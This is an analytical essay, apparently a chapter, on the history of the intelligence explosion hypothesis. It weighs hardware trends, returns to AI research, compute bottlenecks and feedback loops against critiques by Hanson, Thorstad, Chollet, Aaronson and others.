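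He illustrated this with a calculation. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. Then the engineers become software and run on the chips they design. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so they do the next 18 months of work in 9 months, the next in 4.5, and so on. The times add up to a finite total:

$$18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + \dots = 36 \text{ months}$$

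*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a smooth version, which he presented as an illustration of feedback and not as a forecast. If $y$ is the amount of time the engineers have experienced, computer speed is $e^y$, and since that speed also sets how fast they experience time,

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = e^y$$

In terms of the speed $s = e^y$, this becomes $ds/dt = s^2$, which is the case $k = 2$ in the table. Speed now increases continuously instead of in jumps, so the total falls from 36 months to about 26.

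The result depends on every doubling needing the same amount of work. When Yudkowsky pressed him, Kurzweil suggested that Moore's law might become more difficult at the same rate as the machines became better at solving problems. If each doubling needs twice as much work as the last, engineers who think twice as fast gain nothing, and every doubling takes 18 months. More generally, if the work grows by a factor of $w$ with each doubling, and $w$ is less than 2, the total is

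$$\frac{18}{1 - w/2} \text{ months}$$

With $w$ at 1.5, for example, it is 72 months. If $w$ is above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last. Yudkowsky thought it would be a strange coincidence if chips suddenly became much harder to improve just as AI took over the research. He accepted that the difficulty might rise later, but expected large gains before then.

The engineers would also have to do more than think, and Yudkowsky assumed that their robots and sensors, along with the rest of the economy, would speed up as much as their minds. On those assumptions, even a long pause in chip progress would matter little. If chip speeds stopped improving for ten years of the engineers' time while they ran 64 times as fast as people, the pause would last about two months for everyone else.

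Some of this feedback exists already, since engineers design chips on computers. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that it was weak. He wrote that if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the future, chips might double in power every 17 months instead of 18. A former Intel employee disagreed in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He estimated that such computers would let the company finish a chip design hundreds of times faster, because engineers have to simulate their designs before making them. But he assumed no gain in the manufacturing process, which depends largely on physical experiments. If he was right, manufacturing would limit the benefit of faster design.

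### Problems that get harder

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, Hanson made the most direct attack on the assumption of constant difficulty. He thought some readers pictured an engineer that redesigns itself to be 1 percent smarter and then repeats the task, a little faster each time. If the first round takes a month and the task never gets harder, the engineer becomes infinitely intelligent after 101 months. Hanson replied that people generally make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and factory workers improve quickly at a new job and then more slowly.

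He also had evidence from whole societies. Average IQ scores rose steadily for most of the twentieth century but did not accelerate. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law. He concluded that the engineers' tasks had become harder as they got better at them.

Yudkowsky answers that nobody in these examples could use the gains to build a better brain. Farmers, scientists and engineers passed on tools and ideas, but their brains stayed essentially the same size and speed. Chalmers made a similar point about IQ scores, which would rise by 90 points in 300 years at three points a decade. That might give people AI+ levels of intelligence but would fall far short of AI++. These replies explain why history contains no intelligence explosion, but they don't show that a better brain would escape the problem Hanson described, since the easiest improvements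 to a brain would also come first.

Hanson expected fast growth in a world with intelligent machines. Yudkowsky cites a 1998 model in which Hanson assumed that people could turn computers into skilled workers by running copies of scanned brains, and the economy doubled in months. That growth came mainly from having more workers. Yudkowsky expected faster, larger and better-designed minds to matter much more, pointing out that no number of chimpanzees could do a human scientist's work.

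### Thorstad on growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad took up Hanson's criticism in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published online in 2024 and in print in 2025. Thorstad (2024) is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he objects that advocates assume extraordinary growth without good enough evidence.

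Even exponential growth is often too slow to produce an intelligence explosion. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Many advocates therefore assume that growth is faster than exponential. In one model that Bostrom published in 2014, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

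Thorstad warns that such growth rarely lasts. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026. The curve fitted many centuries of data well, but birth rates fell, and the population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. A good fit to past acceleration is therefore weak evidence that the acceleration will continue through several more factors of ten.

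He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of research led to more than 40 new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, according to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and the industry kept Moore's law going by spending far more on research.

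The semiconductor figures weaken the case for self-improvement less than they seem to. If progress continued at a steady rate while productivity fell eighteen-fold, research effort must have grown about eighteen-fold. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. With that increase included, Yudkowsky's engineers would need 42 months instead of 36.

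Falling research productivity slows progress when the number of researchers stays the same. When research produces more research, progress depends on whether output rises faster than the effort needed to keep it rising. Chips easily met this condition, but most other fields have done much worse. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that each doubling of research effort yields only about a third of a doubling in productivity for the US economy as a whole. Thorstad is right that advocates must show that improving AI is more like improving chips than finding new drugs.

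### Chollet and linear science

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued against the intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He wrote that science as a whole is already a self-improving system, since scientists invent better instruments and methods and use them to do more science. The number of scientists and the power of their computers have grown exponentially, yet he saw only roughly linear progress.

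Chollet gave several reasons. The founders of a field make the easy discoveries. Newcomers have to learn more before they can contribute, and they specialize more narrowly. Researchers also find it harder to keep up with one another as their numbers grow, since ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk and a hundred form 4,950. He expected any system that improves itself to meet similar obstacles, which would grow as the system did.

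Yudkowsky had already accepted much of this evidence. He suspected that in many fields, exponentially growing investment was producing roughly constant progress each year. But he blamed social causes, and thought each new researcher lowered the average contribution. An AI that became faster or more capable would not need to coordinate with itself the way researchers do with each other, though a company running a million copies of one might face some of the problems Chollet described.

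The evidence also depends on measuring scientific progress, for which nobody has a good unit. A discovery that looks like one more step in physics may be worth far more to the economy than the last one. Chess ratings have the same problem, because progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Chollet's argument is most convincing as a reason to doubt that feedback alone leads to an intelligence explosion. It has little bearing on AI research in particular, where progress is easier to measure.

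### Experiments and institutions

In 1998, More objected that the outside world would slow even a very fast mind of human ability. It would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organizations. Businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became apparent, because they first had to reorganize their work. He expected progress to speed up impressively, but thought large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

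In a 2008 essay, Kelly criticized the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as aging and cancer, which he called "thinkism." A superintelligent AI could read every paper on cancer, but if the papers do not contain enough data, somebody has to collect more, which takes time because cells have to grow.

Faster thinking can speed up research only so much if experiments take as long as before. Suppose thinking takes up 90 percent of a project's time and experiments take up 10 percent. If the researchers think a million times faster, the project finishes only about ten times sooner. If experiments take up half of the time, faster thinking can at most double the pace.

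The usual reply is that better minds need fewer experiments, because they choose more informative ones and learn more from each. Yudkowsky also considers minds that run a million times faster than ours. In about 21 hours, they would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing. He finds it hard to believe that such minds would still take 18 months to produce their next generation of computers. They would probably take less time, but they might well spend nearly all of it waiting for manufacturing.

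Some fields depend much less than others on slow experiments. A biologist testing a drug against aging may need years. AI software depends on slow experiments very little, because researchers can write a new algorithm, run it and measure the result on a computer. This is one reason recent studies of self-improvement concentrate on AI software.

### Measuring the returns to AI research

Good's argument leaves open how many times the output of AI research doubles when the research effort doubles. By 2025, researchers had begun to estimate this number, the returns to research ($r$). Much of this work comes from Forethought, a nonprofit research organization.

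If $E$ is the total effort so far, and capability is $I = E^r$, then effort builds up in proportion to $I$ once AI does all the research. From these two assumptions it follows that

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \propto I^{\,2 - 1/r}$$

This is the earlier growth equation with $k = 2 - 1/r$. When $r$ is above 1, $k$ is also above 1 and progress accelerates. When $r$ is below 1, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

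*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that a doubling of effort brought between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency in several areas of software. It also cites work by Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden, who also counted other kinds of improvement and made further adjustments. Their central estimate of $r$ for AI software was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

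The next table shows what that range implies if the first doubling after full automation takes one month and there are no other obstacles.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | about 1,500 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | about 6 months |
| 3.6 | 39 percent shorter | about 2.5 months |

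At either the central or the highest estimate, a thousandfold gain would take well under a year. At the lowest estimate, AI would make a few quick improvements and then almost stop. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone would produce accelerating progress at about 50 percent.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, reaches a somewhat more confident conclusion. Eth and Davidson compared the recent rate of improvement in AI software with growth in the number of human researchers, which they used as a stand-in for research effort. They found that the software probably improved faster than the effort grew. If so, the first systems able to automate all of AI development might create dramatically more advanced ones within months, without any new chips.

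In a separate 2025 study, Davidson and Houlden estimated a probability of about 60 percent that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. Three years of progress in one would be a very large change, but far short of the infinitely fast progress that some people associate with the word "singularity."

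### Computing power as a bottleneck

Estimates based on the number of researchers may overstate how much adding researchers alone would achieve. AI companies were also buying far more chips over the same period, and researchers used many of them to test ideas, so some of the progress may have come from the extra chips. A million artificial researchers would have to share whatever chips their company already owned.

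Economists describe this kind of problem with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that labor and computing power matter equally at first, and that a company then gets unlimited labor but no more chips. When $\sigma$ is below 1, research can speed up by at most a factor of

$$2^{\,\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

A small error in estimating $\sigma$ can change this limit greatly. The limit is 2 if $\sigma$ is 0.5, 16 if $\sigma$ is 0.8 and 512 if $\sigma$ is 0.9. When $\sigma$ is 1 or more, there is no limit, because enough clever researchers could make up for any shortage of chips.

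Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure $\sigma$ in 2025 with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their first model gave a value of about 2.6, which would mean that chips are no obstacle. Their second accounted for frontier experiments getting more expensive as the leading AI models get larger. It gave a value of about zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding chips achieves nothing. With only four companies and about ten years of data, they couldn't say which model was right.

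Another 2025 study gives some support to the second. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made AI training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the individual improvements on small models and surveyed work on others. Together, these improvements explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing an older kind of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing power used. If the best ideas help mainly at a large scale, researchers need large experiments to find them, and past progress in software depended more on hardware growth than it seems.

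Defenders of a software explosion can answer that researchers could adapt by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and making each test more efficient. They can add that AI systems might be much better at this than human researchers. This answer is reasonable, but nobody knows how much more efficient experiments can become.

### Feedback through chips and factories

A chip shortage would not necessarily end the process, because AI could also help produce more chips. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves its own software. In the second, it designs better chips, doing the mental work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In the third, robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

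| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | about 50% | $10^{13}$ |
| Chip technology | many months | about 65% | $10^{6}$ |
| Chip production | years to build factories | about 80% | $10^{5}$, or $10^{14}$ using all the sun's energy |

The gains are in "effective compute," a measure that counts better software as if it were additional computing power. The chances apply only if AI has already automated the work and no war or regulation interferes, so they are higher than the overall chances of such gains.

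Davidson and colleagues expect automation to reach software first, since companies can produce the training data themselves and test the results quickly, and factories last. The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are therefore also the slowest to start. Chip technology gets a high figure because a doubling of research has historically led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar, the same ratio that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply. Robots that build robots depend even less on new ideas, because twice as many robots can build twice as many more, as long as raw materials last.

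The estimated chance of acceleration is about 75 percent with software and chip technology together, and about 90 percent with all three loops. If the loops were independent, the figures would be about 82 and 96 percent. The lower estimates are reasonable because an obstacle that weakened one loop, such as ideas getting harder to find, would probably weaken the others.

The delays also limit how sudden an explosion could be. The smooth equation leaves them out, so when $r$ is 3.6 and the first doubling takes a month, the tenth takes about eight hours. That is impossible if every improvement requires a new three-month training run, although developers can make some improvements to a finished model much faster, and AI might shorten the training. Factories are a much bigger obstacle because they take years to build. An explosion that needed all three loops might therefore look, at least in its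 early years, like a very fast industrial boom.

Davidson and colleagues express the possible gains as jumps in ability the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. In recent years, each such jump has taken about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If that relationship holds, software could provide about four more jumps, better chip technology about two, and more chips between two and five. Chalmers's AI++ is supposed to be as far above the best human minds as they are above a mouse's. Nobody knows how many jumps that would take, because nobody has measured the distance from mouse to human in the same units.

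## What the curves were for: dates, illustration and existence proof

Advocates of an intelligence explosion can describe it without a chart of computing power, because a mind that could design better minds would matter as much in 2300 as in 2030. Most discussed such charts anyway, for different purposes. Vinge used the hardware trend to choose his dates, Yudkowsky used it to illustrate feedback, and Goertzel treated Kurzweil's forecasts as a sign that at least one route to AGI existed. Some later advocates mentioned the curves mainly to deny that their case depended on them, though sometimes it did.

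### Vinge's dates

In the original text of his NASA paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He based this "largely" on the steady progress of computer hardware over the previous few decades, but left out the word "largely" in the version published in *Whole Earth Review* later that year. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making the same claim for thirty years, so Vinge also gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

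Those limits are close to 2002 and 2032, the dates between which most participants in the 1992 Thinking Machines workshop expected hardware to become as powerful as a brain. Vinge did not describe a calculation, but he explained why hardware came first. He thought it probably foolish to expect human-level AI on anything less powerful than a brain. A weaker computer might in principle run a humanlike mind slowly, but he found this far-fetched because writing the software would take many false starts and experiments. On a machine with a thousandth of a brain's power, each test of an hour's thought would take about six weeks. He therefore expected self-aware machines to arrive only after hardware became substantially more powerful than the brain.

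Vinge's argument relied on better hardware for the Singularity itself as well as for its date, since all his routes to superhuman intelligence except the biological one depended on it. In notes he added to the essay in 2003, he wrote that even the biological route depended indirectly on hardware.

The dependence also ran the other way, since chips get harder to design as they gain parts, and hardware can keep improving only if computers take over more of the design work. Four engineers usually get credit for Intel's first microprocessor, which had 2,300 transistors. At that ratio, Intel's Pentium of 1993, with 3.1 million transistors, would have needed a team of about 5,400, and a single piece of silicon in Nvidia's Blackwell processor would have needed 180 million people. Engineers avoided this by writing programs that lay out and check circuits.

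Vinge wrote that if this kind of automation stopped keeping up, the hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up."

The trend could therefore also serve as an early warning. If the curve kept rising, design software was probably keeping pace with the difficulty of the chips. If it flattened, that would be evidence against the Singularity, and anyone could check for this without knowing the computing power of a brain. Vinge listed similar signs of failure in his September 2005 talk to the Accelerating Change conference. Demand for hardware might fall behind Moore's law, or software might become too weak to support research on new hardware.

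By 2003 Vinge thought the strongest argument against the Singularity was that people might be unable to organize computing power into a superhuman mind, even if that power kept rising to the level required. He recommended watching how well programmers managed large software projects and applied ideas from biology to huge networks of processors. Neither has a standard unit, so neither can be used to predict a date, but he still considered the range of 2005 to 2030 reasonable.

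### Vinge's four scenarios

In April 2005 Vinge spoke at a conference of USENIX, an association for people who build and run computer systems. His slides, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), begin with advice on avoiding foolish predictions: "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated." He also warned against relying on any single grand projection. He preferred to work out several credible futures and watch for signs of each, as the founders of the consulting firm Global Business Network had done with oil prices, though he admitted that this would not cover every surprise.

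He then based three of his four scenarios on possible futures for Moore's law, each of which could happen to any quantity that has been growing exponentially.

| Scenario | Hardware trend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The Machines Stop | grows, then collapses | a disaster wipes out semiconductor technology |
| Legacy Software Forever | grows, then levels off | programmers hit a limit on complexity and live with old software |
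| The Technological Singularity | keeps growing for long enough | people create their superhuman successors |
| Ubiquitous Law Enforcement | grows for at least a few more years | authorities use computers to enforce the law everywhere |

An electromagnetic pulse, for example, could cause the collapse by damaging semiconductors everywhere at once. Vinge suggested encouraging hobbyists who build things without semiconductors, since they might save civilization even if they could not save many lives.

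In the second scenario, hardware progress levels off because of problems with software. Programs get more bloated and deliver less, enormous projects fail, and research in physics and materials science eventually flounders because it relies on software too. Simple, repetitive hardware such as memory chips might keep improving for a while. Vinge had set his novel *A Deepness in the Sky* thousands of years after such a leveling off.

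All of these futures fit the same record of growth up to 2005, so even a carefully fitted curve could not have shown which one was coming. That is a good reason to distrust extrapolation. Vinge no longer treated the trend as a forecast, but he still called the Singularity the most likely non-disastrous future, and his description of it depended on hardware continuing to improve until superhuman minds existed.

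Two years later he gave a talk on the alternatives, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. The explanation for failure he found plausible was that people never learn how to "do the software." In a note for anyone who came across the talk out of context, he repeated that he thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

### Yudkowsky's illustration

Yudkowsky was harsher about trends in the 1998 debate on the Extropians' list. On September 17 he called the argument from Moore's law "specious" unless it came from a computing researcher who could describe exactly how engineers would reach a given level of performance. If such a description gave him technical reasons to think the step possible, he accepted Moore's law as the default assumption about when it would happen.

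He also rejected analogies, including those in favor of the Singularity. By that standard, Vinge's comparison with the rise of humans among the animals was no better as evidence than Hanson's comparisons with economic growth.

In their place he listed eight assumptions, and thought a case for the Singularity usually needed only some of them. One was that software could exceed human intelligence on less computing power than a brain has, at least when designing computers or efficient programs. Another was that nanotechnology or something like it could produce huge amounts of computing power in a short time. Others concerned brain surgery, genetic engineering, links between brains and processors, and running human brains on faster hardware. Several are about how much computing power people could build, but none is a trend. He also listed outcomes he had no argument against, such as nuclear war,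 or a superintelligence that killed itself or left the universe.

The next day Hanson discussed the passage in Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* in which artificial engineers speed up the computers they run on until the speed becomes infinite. He considered it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, and asked what it implied about the past. If the pace of progress depended on the thinking power of all humanity, computers should have been improving for centuries as the population grew, yet for a long time they did not improve at all. If it depended on the number of people working on hardware, the doubling time should have shrunk in proportion as that workforce grew. He believed it had not, but asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that having many people work on computers in 1700 would have achieved much.

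Yudkowsky answered within three hours that the passage was an introduction to positive feedback, not a technical argument for it. He did not even consider it a plausible scenario. He said nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever at the same pace, or that artificial engineers would have exactly human abilities. The passage also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought, all of which he expected to speed up progress.

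For that reason he called it a "least-case argument." Most people would agree that the world will be unrecognizable in a billion years, so their real objection to the Singularity is that it comes too soon. But a mind that ran a billion times faster than ours would experience a billion years in one. He argued that once such minds influence technology, the pace of past human progress is no longer a guide to the pace of future progress.

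Hanson replied, correctly, that a least case needs defending too, because the scenario might be far too optimistic in other respects. Leaving out nanotechnology probably makes the scenario too slow, but assuming that each doubling takes the same amount of work may make it much too fast. The illustration gives no way to tell which error is larger, so it does not set a lower limit. Hanson added that the illustration was by far the most technical argument about timing he had found on Yudkowsky's web pages.

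Yudkowsky declined to produce a better graph. He wrote that he could fake an elaborate one from past trends in computing power, records of economic revolutions and the runs of Eurisko, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb. But he said the result would be "a statistical lie," and he did not want to use mathematics to make his rough models look more rigorous than they were.

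He told Hanson that his confidence in the Singularity came instead from his belief that he could build the AI himself. Given as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he expected to have a machine with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. He thought it would take about ten years with substantially less computing power, and that a large fraction of the 1998 Internet would be enough. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. He took Drexler's word that very fast hardware was feasible, since nanotechnology was outside his own field.

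If he was right, it hardly mattered whether Moore's law continued, because he thought humanity had already passed "the point of no return in 1996." But his case still includes an estimate of how much computing power a mind needs, as Moravec's and Kurzweil's do, and differs from theirs mainly in putting the threshold in the past. It is also harder to check, because readers in 1998 had to trust a 19-year-old's claim about what he could do with a project nobody was offering him, whereas anyone can look up the price of a computer.

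In another message that month, Yudkowsky still described rational debate about the Singularity as partly an argument over how long Moore's law could last. By 2013 he was asking each side to state its assumptions about the returns on investment in intelligence precisely enough that historical evidence, including Moore's law, could contradict them. This was much closer to what Hanson had originally wanted.

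### McDermott and Goertzel on Kurzweil's route

Drew McDermott criticized Kurzweil's reasoning in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Goertzel responded to both in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), published in the same journal.

According to Proulx's (2007) summary of Goertzel's article, McDermott complained that Kurzweil gave no proof that an AI Singularity was upon us. Goertzel's approach did not require such proof. He thought long-term predictions about AGI were very hard, and like Vinge he recommended scenarios, which AI researchers could develop with technology writers and leaders in business and society. His examples included Kurzweil's future, steady incremental progress, a dead end for AGI research, and a "Skynet" scenario, named after the hostile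 AI in the *Terminator* films.

Goertzel also wanted Kurzweil to attach confidence intervals to his predictions, because people tend to be overconfident. Intervals would have improved the predictions, because the 2045 date moves back by well over a decade if the doublings stop speeding up, and a single date doesn't show that.

McDermott's second objection was that scanning a brain into a computer would not explain human intelligence. Goertzel broke Kurzweil's route into four steps: researchers scan human brains, build working emulations of them in software, study the emulations, and use what they learn to create an AGI that can improve itself. McDermott's objection applies to the third step, since a perfect copy of a brain could be as mysterious as the original. But an emulation would be easier to study. Researchers could pause it, record every neuron, change one connection and run it again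 from the same starting point, none of which they can do with a living person. They would be more likely to understand intelligence this way, though they still might not.

Goertzel defended the route as an existence proof. He argued that Kurzweil's curves for computing power and brain scanning show that there is at least one way to reach AGI, whether or not anyone uses it. Kurzweil had taken a similar position in *One Half an Argument*, his 2001 reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier.

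The brain is an existence proof that requires no curve, but it doesn't show that people could ever build a mind. Kurzweil's route is meant to fill this gap by letting researchers copy a mind before they have a theory of how minds work. It is a weaker proof, because nobody has carried out the route and the claim that it would work relies on extending two trends far enough. If scanners stopped improving before they could record the details that matter, the proof would fail. An existence proof based on a curve therefore needs the curve to reach a certain height, but not by a certain year.

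McDermott also accused Kurzweil of circularity, and the charge fits at least one part of Kurzweil's case. Kurzweil expected rising computing power to lead to machine intelligence, and machine intelligence to keep Moore's law going afterward. The argument isn't circular up to the late 2020s, because human engineers do all the work. After that, Kurzweil uses the curve to predict the progress of machines that the curve itself depends on, so it isn't independent evidence about them. The existence proof avoids this problem because reaching the first AGI requires only the part of the curve that people can produce on their own.

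McDermott's remaining objection was that machines could not realistically keep increasing their abilities "without limit." Taken literally, this is correct, and Kurzweil agreed, but the physical limit he accepted is too high to restrain a Singularity much. The objection is more serious if some other limit comes first, such as improvements getting harder to find.

Goertzel thought that connecting learning programs to characters in online virtual worlds could succeed earlier than a full emulation of the brain. His example was a talking parrot in Second Life, a popular virtual world of the time. Each parrot would have its own knowledge and habits and a built-in motive to use language correctly, and it would learn from conversations with thousands of people. Humanlike characters, such as a baby, could learn the same way. They would lack the biases people are born with but have far more teachers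 than any child.

The qualitative argument does not depend on Kurzweil's dates, and Goertzel did not defend them. He praised Kurzweil for getting the public interested in AGI but considered him too confident. He contrasted him with Vinge, who emphasized how little anyone could know about what was coming. Goertzel still regarded the Singularity as a serious hypothesis and thought people might achieve AGI within his readers' lifetimes.

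### The 2008 list of objections

On January 29, 2008, Thomas McCabe posted *Singularity Objections* to SL4, an email list on the Singularity that Yudkowsky had founded. One objection it covered was that Kurzweil's graphs are unrealistic. McCabe replied that the case for believing AI may be near "does not depend on Ray Kurzweil's predictions," and referred readers to another entry for the reasons.

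In that entry, McCabe answered the objection that extrapolating graphs proves nothing. He agreed that there was no certain evidence, but wrote that increasing processing power and better brain scanning seemed likely to produce AI in the near future. He added that by some estimates the best supercomputers could already match the brain, and comparable machines would be cheap and common within a few decades. He mentioned a team that had simulated one second of activity in a network as complex as half a mouse brain, and IBM's Blue Brain project, which he described as an attempt to simulate the whole human brain. He also argued that even without brain scanning, more processing power would make it easier to evolve an artificial mind by a process like natural selection.

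These are the main parts of Kurzweil's argument without his charts. McCabe had separated his case from Kurzweil's figures, but he still relied on the trends they describe. Elsewhere on the list, he answered the objection that Moore's law was slowing down by saying that transistor counts had kept rising into 2008 and that engineers expected at least another decade of growth. He could have conceded the slowdown if his case had been independent of the curves.

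The difficulty is the word "near." An advocate can point to the brain as evidence that AI is possible, but claiming that it may arrive soon requires some reason to think the missing pieces are on their way. In 2008, computing power was the piece with the best track record.

### Bostrom on curve-fitting

In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) wrote that the book was not about "exponential growth," and he gave up the word "singularity" because people used it in so many confused senses. He then discussed an extrapolation that he did not intend to rely on.

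Hanson estimated that the world economy took 224,000 years to double in the hunter-gatherer era, 909 years in the farming era and 6.3 years in the industrial era. The move to farming shortened the doubling time by a factor of about 250, and the move to industry by a factor of about 140. Another speedup of similar size would cut the industrial doubling time to between 9 and 16 days. It is hard to imagine an economy growing that fast without minds much faster than ours, so someone who trusted the pattern might take it as evidence that machine intelligence is coming.

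Bostrom put little weight on this extrapolation, and two transitions are very few to extrapolate from. He wrote that the case for taking a machine intelligence revolution seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises" or on past economic growth, because there were stronger reasons. By contrast, his 1998 article had relied on hardware progress for its estimated date.

Bostrom's disclaimer holds up better than McCabe's because he was defending a more modest claim. He argued that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's existence, so people should study the possibility with the utmost seriousness even if its probability were only moderately small. An argument for taking precautions doesn't have to show that the event is likely or when it will happen.

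When he did discuss timing, he stressed how little anyone knew. Since the 1940s, forecasters had often placed human-level AI about twenty years ahead, and the expected date had moved back by a year every year. He remarked that twenty years is a convenient distance for a prediction because it is close enough to attract attention but leaves time for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. He relied on surveys of experts instead of a chart. Their combined median answers gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. The curves may still have influenced these estimates, since some of the experts may have had hardware trends in mind when they answered.

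Bostrom also used trends for smaller questions. He noted that programs for the board game Go had been improving by about one rank a year, and that at this rate they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, less than two years after the book came out, because a new method had outperformed the ones behind the trend. In a later chapter, Bostrom used Moore's law to argue against a shortcut to AI, which was to repeat the evolution of intelligence by brute force, much as McCabe had hoped to do. He estimated the computing power this would take and concluded that even another century of Moore's law would not provide enough, although a more efficient search might need far less.

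### If computers had stopped improving

Vinge's and McCabe's arguments both depended on computers continuing to improve. If progress had stopped when Vinge published in 1993, his Singularity would have been out of reach, because he thought the hardware of the time was too weak and all his routes to the Singularity ultimately required something better. Over the next dozen years he came to treat the trend as a sign worth watching rather than the basis of a forecast, but the Singularity still depended on it. McCabe played down the trend even less than Vinge did. If progress had stopped when he published in 2008, a few supercomputers would have matched a brain by some estimates, but he would have had little reason to expect AI soon.

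Yudkowsky's 1998 argument did not depend on the curve continuing, since he believed that the computers already connected to the Internet were enough. But readers could disregard the curve's future only if they trusted his judgment of his own abilities. Goertzel's position is in between. He could do without Kurzweil's schedule, but the existence proof would have failed if scanners and computers never became good enough to emulate a brain. He would then have needed his virtual parrots to work on the machines of 2007.

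If growth in computing power had halted in 2014, Bostrom could have kept his main argument almost unchanged. People would still have had reason to ask what a superhuman machine might do, and better software might still have produced one. But such a machine would have been less likely, and he would have had to decide whether the remaining probability justified the concern.

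## Whether the argument can do without the curves

Advocates' claims about the Singularity vary widely in strength, and giving up the curves weakens some more than others. Some advocates claim only that a Singularity will happen eventually, while others expect it within decades. Bostrom claimed in 2014 that a Singularity was likely enough to deserve preparation. Critics object that without a measured trend, advocates give no date, infer that a Singularity will happen because it could, or make claims that are impossible to refute.

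### An argument without a date

None of the five premises includes a rate, so they predict a radical change but not when it will happen. Suppose the change has the same chance of starting every year. Whether that chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, the change will almost certainly come if civilization lasts long enough. But it is 26 percent likely within 30 years if the yearly chance is 1 in 100, and 0.3 percent likely if it is 1 in 10,000. Anyone deciding what to do now needs to know which yearly chance is closer to the truth, and that can't be worked out from the premises. Goertzel conceded that timing matters when he wrote that nobody needs to fuss yet about a Transcension 10,000 years away.

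The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pressed this point in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He agreed that people might build superintelligent AI and upload their brains within a century, and that no known law of physics forbids it. But he saw no good reason to think that any of this was near, even if "near" meant before 2300. Work in theoretical computer science had taught him that people can state a problem clearly and still have no idea how far away the solution is. He preferred to ask which easier questions researchers would have to answer first. If forced to guess, he would have put human-level AI many centuries or even millennia away.

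Aaronson also objected to the claim that the Singularity will happen eventually. Advocates often argue that nobody has found a reason why it can't. He thought this argument got weaker the further away the goal was, because people would have more time to discover that it was the wrong goal. He asked whether there was any forecast about the twenty-first century from before 1950 that didn't now seem mostly quaint.

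Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Moore's law was useless for timing AI, because AI depended on research breakthroughs. But he accused Aaronson of mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. He wrote that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible when they were a century away, and still looked that way when they were five years away.

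Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built on this reply in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by distinguishing easy predictions from hard ones. In a passage that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they point out that nobody can predict the winning lottery numbers, but anyone can predict that a particular ticket will almost certainly lose. They think it is easy to predict the eventual result of building superhuman AI but hard to predict when it will come.

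*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the book's online supplement, compares AI with nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard warned the US government about atomic bombs in 1939, but he could not have predicted that the first one would be ready to test six years later.

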